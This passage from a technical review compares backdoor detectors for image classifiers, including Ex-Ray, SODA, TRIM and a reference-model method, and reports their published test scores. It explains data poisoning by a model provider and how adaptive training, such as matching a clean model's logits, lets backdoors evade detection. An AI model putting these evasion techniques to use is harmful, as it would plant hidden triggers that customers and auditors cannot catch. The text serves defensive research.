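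An attacker can weaken Beatrix by training the model so that triggered images have Gram matrices like those of the target class. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 1%, strengthening this training cut detection from 87.2% to 51.7%, while the model's accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 89.8%. Ma and colleagues emphasise a stronger version that also ruins the model, but the milder one already seems worthwhile for an attacker.

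TRIM, described in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026), also checks incoming pictures but needs only the model's outputs. It uses a segmentation program to divide a picture into regions, then paints over one region at a time with plausible content and runs the model again. If the output changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious, and at the end it repaints all the marked regions together. It uses internal features only from a separate network, to help recognise regions it has already checked.

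Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average attack success rate from 97.94% to 3.77%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.89% to 85.83%. With two separate triggers in each image, the success rate fell from 91.56% to 3.45%. TRIM also reduced the success rate of VSSC, which the paper classes as a semantic attack, from 91.61% to 5.13% on a ten-class version of ImageNet.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test TRIM on composite attacks. One of its known weaknesses is that repainting one trigger may change nothing if another is enough to produce the wrong answer. A composite trigger should be easier in this respect, because it needs both people and repainting either one breaks it. The size of the people is a greater obstacle. TRIM avoids erasing the main subject by ignoring regions that cover more than a quarter of the picture, and each person in a composite picture may be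 larger than that. Rare-feature and foreign-category backdoors are harder still, because there is no separate region to repaint when the trigger is the colour of a car or when the whole picture shows fruit.

Black-box access doesn't have to mean waiting for an attack. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, search for triggers before deployment using only the model's outputs. They try many variants of known types, such as patches, blends, filters and warps, and treat any trigger with a high success rate as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. For composite triggers this rule would condemn nearly every model, since Tao and colleagues found patterns covering half the picture that worked almost perfectly in clean ones. Looking at internal features is one way to avoid that, but few of these methods have been tried where it would matter most:

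| Detector | What it compares | What it needs | Evidence on composite backdoors | Evidence on semantic backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Each neuron's effect on different classes | Model weights; clean pictures (5% of the training set) | None | Found all 14 rare-feature backdoors in its authors' test |
| DL-TND | Features produced by a shared pattern and by patterns for single pictures | Model weights; 2–5 clean pictures per class | None | None |
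| DF-TND | Logits before and after raising hidden activations | Model weights; random noise is enough | None | None |
| FeatureRE | Features of a recovered trigger and ordinary features | Model weights; a few clean pictures | Unclear | Unclear |
| BAN | Answers with and without neuron noise and ordinary features | Model weights; a few clean pictures | None among the attacks it describes | None among the attacks it describes |
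| CSO | Features of a constructed input and of the suspected target class | Model weights; about 10 clean pictures per class | None among its 13 listed attacks | None among its 13 listed attacks |
| Beatrix | Gram matrices of an incoming picture and of clean pictures | Model weights; about 30 clean pictures per class; triggered inputs | Caught 92% of triggered pictures at 5% false positives, on CIFAR-10 | None on unaltered pictures |
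| TRIM | The model's answers before and after repainting a region | The model's answers; triggered inputs | None | Cut the success of VSSC from 92% to 5% |

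## Independent tests on semantic backdoors

Berta and colleagues appear to have published the only test of Ex-Ray by an outside group. They ran it and four other detectors on models with foreign-category backdoors, where the attacker adds, for example, pictures of fruit to the class "horse". Ex-Ray's scores were close to those of random guessing.

The test comes from a paper that proposes a detector for a specific situation. A consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer and orders a model from a company that trains models for clients. The authority supplies the training pictures and knows the training recipe, but the company could secretly add pictures of its own. Repeating the training and comparing the weights would not show whether it had, because parallel hardware and rounding errors make even two honest runs produce different weights.

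### How the detectors were compared

For each setting, Berta and colleagues trained 14 clean and 14 backdoored ResNet-18 models. To make a backdoored model, they picked one class at random and added pictures from a foreign category to it. For CIFAR-10, these pictures came from a group of related classes in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For Imagenette, they came from one of the ImageNet classes that Imagenette leaves out. The researchers put a backdoor in only one class per model because they expected this to be the hardest case for their detector.

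Each dataset had three pools, which differed in how much adversarial training the models received. An ordinary classifier can often change its answer after a change to the pixels that is too small to see. In adversarial training, an attack program looks for the most harmful small change to each training picture, and the model then learns from the altered picture with the correct label:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\; \max_{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f(\hat{x},\theta),\,y\big)$$

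One pool had no adversarial training, one used ε = 4/255 and one used ε = 8/255. ε limits how far each colour value may change, so these two settings allow changes of up to 4 and 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The team ran Ex-Ray from its public code with a threshold of 0.8 and adapted its image preprocessing. They gave it 20 images per class, first from the test set and then from the training set. Liu and colleagues call half that number typical, so a shortage of images is unlikely to explain the result. The team ran K-Arm and DF-TND with default settings, and K-Arm examined every pair of classes. For SODA, they reported the best result from several recommended settings.

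The fifth detector, SCALE-UP, checks single pictures. It multiplies all the pixel values by a constant and runs the model again, because pictures with a trigger tend to keep their label. To judge a whole model, Berta and colleagues combined its scores over a set of pictures and chose the threshold that gave the highest J on the pool.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, ε = 4/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, ε = 4/255 | Imagenette, ε = 8/255 |
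|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-Ray, test pictures | – | – | – | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Ex-Ray, training pictures | – | – | – | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DF-TND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – | – |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| SCALE-UP, generated pictures | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| SCALE-UP, test pictures | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
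| SCALE-UP, training pictures | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

All the scores are values of Youden's J, and a dash means that the paper gives no score.

### How close the scores are to guessing

On 28 models, a J of 0.21 means 17 correct verdicts, while guessing gives 14 on average. According to the paper's table of p-values, the probability of getting at least 17 right by guessing is 0.17. It falls below the customary 0.05 only at 19 correct verdicts, or a J of 0.36, and none of Ex-Ray's six runs came near this. As adversarial training gets stronger, the scores also fall with test pictures but rise with training pictures, an inconsistency one would expect from noise.

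These tests included too few models to rule out a weak signal. The 95% confidence interval for 17 correct verdicts out of 28 corresponds to a J between about −0.15 and 0.53. But the pools are large enough to rule out performance like that reported by Liu and colleagues for composite backdoors. A detector with their pooled accuracy of 0.855 would get 17 or fewer of 28 models right only about once in 900 tries.

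Berta and colleagues also ran Ex-Ray on a mixed pool of 50 Imagenette models, half of them backdoored. Fifteen of the 25 backdoored models came from a provider trying to evade detection. Ex-Ray classified 24 of the 50 models correctly with test pictures (J = −0.04) and 27 with training pictures (J = 0.08). K-Arm had a J of 0.

DF-TND had a J of 0 on CIFAR-10 because it classified every model as clean. Its highest score for any of them was 14.22, far below the default threshold of 100. A lower threshold would have helped if the backdoored models scored higher than the clean ones, but the paper doesn't report whether they did. K-Arm's score of 0.36 on ordinary CIFAR-10 models is barely significant on its own, but it is one of many scores in the table, and K-Arm scored 0 or below everywhere else. Berta and colleagues suggest that K-Arm fails because semantic backdoors have no small trigger to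 find.

SCALE-UP looks better than Ex-Ray, but its threshold was chosen on the same models used to score it. If the scores of 14 clean and 14 backdoored models were random numbers, the best threshold would still give a J of about 0.20 on average, and most of SCALE-UP's results are close to that. Its highest, 0.50, would occur by chance about 3% of the time with a single way of combining the scores, but the team tried several ways and kept the best, which makes a chance result more likely. SCALE-UP may contain some signal, but less than the table suggests.

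SODA's J of 0.64 means 23 correct verdicts out of 28, and random guessing would do that well only about once in 2,000 tries. Strangely, SODA got this result on the models with the strongest adversarial training and was near chance on ordinary ones, even though Sun and colleagues had reported a perfect result on 21 models with and without rare-feature backdoors. When the attacker put a different foreign category into each of the ten classes, SODA's J was 0.14 on ordinary models and 0.21 on the most strongly adversarially trained ones. SODA looks for one class that differs from the others, and no class stands out if all of them have a backdoor.

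The experiment did not include any composite or rare-feature backdoors. Berta and colleagues describe Ex-Ray as the only method they know of that claims to detect composite attacks, but they mention those attacks only as related work. They also give no Ex-Ray scores for CIFAR-10, which Liu and colleagues used for much of their testing. The result is good evidence that this version of Ex-Ray doesn't find foreign-category backdoors in Imagenette models, but it neither supports nor weakens the earlier results on composite backdoors.

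### Possible reasons for Ex-Ray's failure

Berta and colleagues don't analyse why Ex-Ray did so badly, so what follows is inference.

The method needs a victim class, which a foreign-category backdoor doesn't have. The scanner therefore has to start from classes such as trucks or cats, whose images the attacker never tried to get misclassified.

Unlike a composite backdoor, a semantic backdoor also has no trigger pattern that can be added to an ordinary picture. The attacker trained the model on whole pictures of fruit, and that training doesn't require it to answer "horse" when a piece of fruit appears on top of a truck. The truck's features may outweigh the fruit's.

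Even if adding fruit does work, the search may not find it. Let $t$, $h$ and $f$ measure the features of trucks, horses and fruit, and suppose that a backdoored model has the logits

$$z_{\text{truck}} = 2t, \qquad z_{\text{horse}} = 3h + 3f$$

A truck picture has $t=1$ and $h=f=0$. A pattern can make the model answer "horse" by raising either $h$ or $f$ by slightly more than two thirds, and the optimisation doesn't favour either one. As in the Bush family example, Ex-Ray should flag the model only if the search happens to use the attacker's route, which here is raising $f$. Raising $h$ also works in clean models, so a search that always does this will give the same verdict for clean and backdoored models.

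The same paper contains some evidence for this explanation. When the researchers constrained their own search to avoid the natural features of the class "horse", it produced fruit-like pictures for that class in a model with a backdoor that made it classify fruit as horses. The model's weights therefore contained enough information to reconstruct something like the foreign category, at least after adversarial training.

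False alarms could have the opposite cause. Berta and colleagues gave their clean models thousands of foreign pictures, and the models assigned many more of them to some classes than to others. A clean model can therefore have a class that responds to features its own members lack. If the search finds such features, Ex-Ray will treat the trigger as injected. The paper reports only J for Ex-Ray, so we can't tell whether it missed the backdoored models or flagged the clean ones.

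Finally, the settings may not have suited the models. According to the notes in PurduePAML's repository, its main program is the combination of ABS and Ex-Ray for round 3 of TrojAI. Liu and colleagues had fitted the limit on trigger size to each round's traffic-sign models. The only change Berta and colleagues mention is to the input preparation. A size limit that is too low could be especially harmful for adversarially trained models, which tend to be harder to mislead with a small pattern. ABS might then return no triggers, in which case Ex-Ray passes the model as clean.

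The paper doesn't report a control test of Ex-Ray on a few Imagenette models with an ordinary patch backdoor. If Ex-Ray had detected that backdoor, bad settings would be a much less likely explanation.

### Detection with reference models

In the detector that Berta and colleagues propose, the authority trains its own clean and backdoored models from the known data and recipe, then checks whether the provider's model behaves like the clean ones. The authority doesn't search for a trigger or need to guess the provider's foreign category. In the experiments, the category was chosen at random for every backdoored model.

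To compare two models, the authority runs both on the same inputs and measures how far apart their logits are. The measure that worked best is the cosine distance:

$$d(\theta_1,\theta_2,x) = 1 - \frac{\langle z(x,\theta_1),\, z(x,\theta_2)\rangle}{\lVert z(x,\theta_1)\rVert\,\lVert z(x,\theta_2)\rVert}$$

Suppose two models give a picture of a horse the logits (0, 1, 6) and (0, 1, 5), where the third class is "horse". The distance between these outputs is about 0.0005. If a clean model gives a picture of a banana the logits (1, 2, 1) and a backdoored model gives it (0, 1, 5), the distance is 0.44. The authority uses the standard deviation of these distances over all inputs as the distance between the two models. This presumably works because a backdoor in a single class changes the outputs a lot on a few inputs and very little on the rest.

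The provider's model then gets a score, which is its median distance to the authority's clean models:

$$s(\theta) = \text{med}\big(\{d(\theta,\theta_i) : \theta_i \in M\}\big)$$

where $M$ is the set of clean reference models. Because the authority knows which of its own models are backdoored, it can set the threshold that separates them best and apply it to the provider's model. To evaluate the method, the researchers treated each of the 28 models in turn as the provider's and the other 27 as the reference pool.

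The choice of inputs matters. The authority has no fruit pictures, or at least doesn't know that it needs them, so the researchers tried to generate inputs that a backdoor would respond to. They start from a clean picture with label $y$ and its features $h$ in the last layer before the logits. The first step looks for artificial features that give the same answer but point in a different direction:

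$$h^* = \arg\min_{\hat{h}} \left[\gamma\,\frac{\langle h,\hat{h}\rangle}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert\hat{h}\rVert} - \text{softmax}\big(Z(\hat{h})\big)_y\right]$$

Here $Z$ computes the logits from the features, and γ, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the search avoids the features of the clean picture. The second step trains a small image generator until its output has features close to $h^*$ and the model assigns that output to class $y$. Using a generator keeps the results somewhat like real pictures. The researchers made ten inputs per class this way and rejected any that the model classified with less than 50% confidence.

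Ex-Ray checks for foreign features after the search finishes. Here, and in CSO, the search itself has to avoid the natural features of the class, so it cannot stop at an image of an ordinary horse.

The next table gives the J values for several kinds of input. Imagewoof is a set of ImageNet dog breeds. VGGFace2 is a face dataset, and the team used 100 people from it.

| Inputs for the comparison | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, ε = 4/255 | Imagewoof, ordinary | VGGFace2, ordinary |
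|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated (inverted) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Adversarially altered test pictures | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Test pictures | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Training pictures | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.43 |

With adversarial training and ordinary test pictures, the method separated clean and backdoored models perfectly in two of these pools. This is a little surprising, since none of the test pictures shows a foreign object. Training a model to include fruit in one of its classes apparently changes its outputs on trucks and cats too. Even the perfect scores are uncertain, because a J of 1.00 on 28 models has a lower confidence limit of 0.80.

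The method also worked fairly well on other architectures. On ordinary CIFAR-10 models, test images gave a J of 1.00 for a WideResNet, 1.00 for a vision transformer and 0.86 for a ConvNeXt. Generated inputs were less reliable, with J values of 0.57, 0.86 and 0.21, respectively. Adding more than a few models to the reference pool improved the results little.

It carried over less well to other datasets. No kind of input was best in every column of the results table, and on faces the generated inputs did no better than guessing. Berta and colleagues suspect this is because the face models had no adversarial training, but they did not train any face models that way. An authority can test each kind of input on its own reference models and choose the best, which is reasonable as long as the provider isn't trying to hide the backdoor.

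These scores can't be compared fairly with Ex-Ray's, because the reference method had the whole training set, the training recipe and 27 labelled models, while Ex-Ray had one model and 20 pictures per class. But the scores do show that the backdoors left a detectable trace in the models, so Ex-Ray's failure can't be explained by backdoors that barely changed the models.

### When the provider knows the method

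A provider who knows how the authority compares models can train for the comparison. In the attack that Berta and colleagues tested, the provider first trains a clean model $\theta^*$, then uses it as the starting point for a backdoored one. The loss for each training picture is

$$\alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x,\theta),y\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}_D(x,y)\,d(\theta^*,\theta,x)$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, trains the model to predict the labels, including the false ones. The second trains it to match the clean model's logits, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}_D$ restricts this term to the clean pictures. A low α hides the backdoor better but makes it less reliable.

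Against this attack, test pictures were much less useful, because the provider had trained the model to look clean on that kind of input. Generated inputs worked best. On the mixed pool of 50 models, they gave a J of 0.72, compared with 0.48 for test pictures, when the authority had 180 reference models, including some trained with the same attack. With 28 reference models, the averages were 0.68 for generated inputs and 0.39 for test pictures. Universal Litmus Patterns, an older method that trains a classifier on a large collection of models, had a J of 0.28 with the same 180 models, though its design assumes that all the backdoors share a trigger.

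The inputs that work best against an adaptive provider failed on VGGFace2. The team tested the adaptive attack only on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette models with adversarial training, and it is unclear which inputs, if any, would work for face recognition against a provider who expects the test.

Berta and colleagues estimate that training the reference models takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model. The authority only has to do this once and can reuse the threshold on other providers, as long as the test task stays secret. A provider who trained for fewer epochs than agreed could also fail the test, though the researchers argue that a customer would want to know about that too.

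The need for the data and recipe restricts the method's use more than its price does. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has neither, and the researchers say the method can't test services built on a provider's private data. It also can't inspect models the provider has already sold to others. It tests models made to order, and a provider who suspects a test can deliver a clean one.

### Independent evidence on composite backdoors

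No outside group appears to have published a test of Ex-Ray on composite backdoors. The closest substitute is *FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which tested several detectors, including ABS, the scanner that normally supplies Ex-Ray's triggers. Its composite models classify CIFAR-10 pictures and follow Lin and colleagues' method of joining two half-pictures. Fu, Zhang and colleagues also trained ImageNet models with a semantic backdoor that makes them classify a sheep in a green meadow as a wolf. For each kind of backdoor, they used 30% of the models to set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the clean ones, then measured performance on the rest.

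| Detector | Composite: backdoored models caught | Composite: clean models flagged | Sheep in a meadow: caught | Sheep in a meadow: clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 16% | 3% | 31% | 1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 0% | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| DF-TND | 0% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| STRIP | 0% | 3% | 8% | 5% |
| ANP | 90% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| FreeEagle | 86% | 5% | 62% | 5% |

ABS has a J of 0.13 on the composite models. Liu and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 counts for ABS without Ex-Ray give a J of 0.15. The two groups chose very different thresholds, but both found that ABS alone hardly detects composite backdoors. Their agreement supports the baseline in the Ex-Ray paper but doesn't confirm the improvement from adding Ex-Ray.

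FreeEagle needs no pictures at all. It splits the network at a middle layer and, for each class, constructs artificial features that the later layers assign to that class as confidently as possible. It then looks at the probabilities these features give to all the other classes. If $v$ lists the average probability that each class receives from the others' features, the anomaly score is

$$\frac{\max(v) - Q_3}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

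where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of $v$. A high score means that one class gets unusually much support from features that belong to other classes. (Natural pairs such as cats and dogs can disturb this, so the final version flags models whose score is far from the usual clean value in either direction.)

The earlier toy model of a composite attack suggests why this works. In it, a picture of person A alone gives the logits 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The model predicts A, but C gets a probability of about 24%. Without the attacker's link from A to C, C's logit would be −0.5 and its probability about 7%. Half the trigger is therefore enough to raise the target class's probability, and FreeEagle measures this bias directly, without constructing the other half. A banana backdoor may not produce such a bias, because no ordinary class contains part of a banana.

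ANP is a method for repairing models. Fu and colleagues turned it into a detector by disturbing a model's neurons and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. Its 90% is encouraging for detectors such as BAN that also disturb neurons, though BAN adds a feature mask that nobody seems to have tried on models with composite backdoors. The 90% also depends on a threshold set for this one kind of backdoor. With a single threshold for all the datasets and attacks in the study, ANP caught 33% of backdoored models, ABS 21% and FreeEagle 65%. Those figures include backdoors that are hard to detect for other reasons, but they are closer to what a defender who doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect would get.

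*Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) independently repeats one of the tests of Beatrix, the detector that checks incoming pictures, on a model that classifies a combination of the digits 0 and 1 as a 2. Beatrix caught 87.3% of the triggered pictures at a false positive rate of 5%, close to the 92.11% that Ma and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10. However, this model's accuracy on clean pictures was only 86.1%, while a model with another backdoor in the same study reached 99.1%. Lin and colleagues' composite models lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy on their classification tasks, so a careful attacker would probably build a model that is harder to detect than this one.

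Research on backdoor defences mostly tests attacks other than composite ones. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 in *SoK*. The most common test attacks were BadNets, which uses a fixed patch, and Blend, which lays a faint picture over the input. The newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021. More than 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence. The review's own experiments took more than 170 days of computing time. None of the five attacks they tested was composite or used unaltered pictures as triggers.

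Those experiments also show how badly a defence can transfer between datasets. With the same default settings, the repair method NAD left CIFAR-100 models with 62% to 68% accuracy, but left models for the full ImageNet dataset with 0.1%. Abad and colleagues used default settings throughout the review because they considered this the only fair and realistic choice, but they admit that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. It may also have made Ex-Ray look worse on Imagenette, although a buyer with one unfamiliar model would have little to tune it on.
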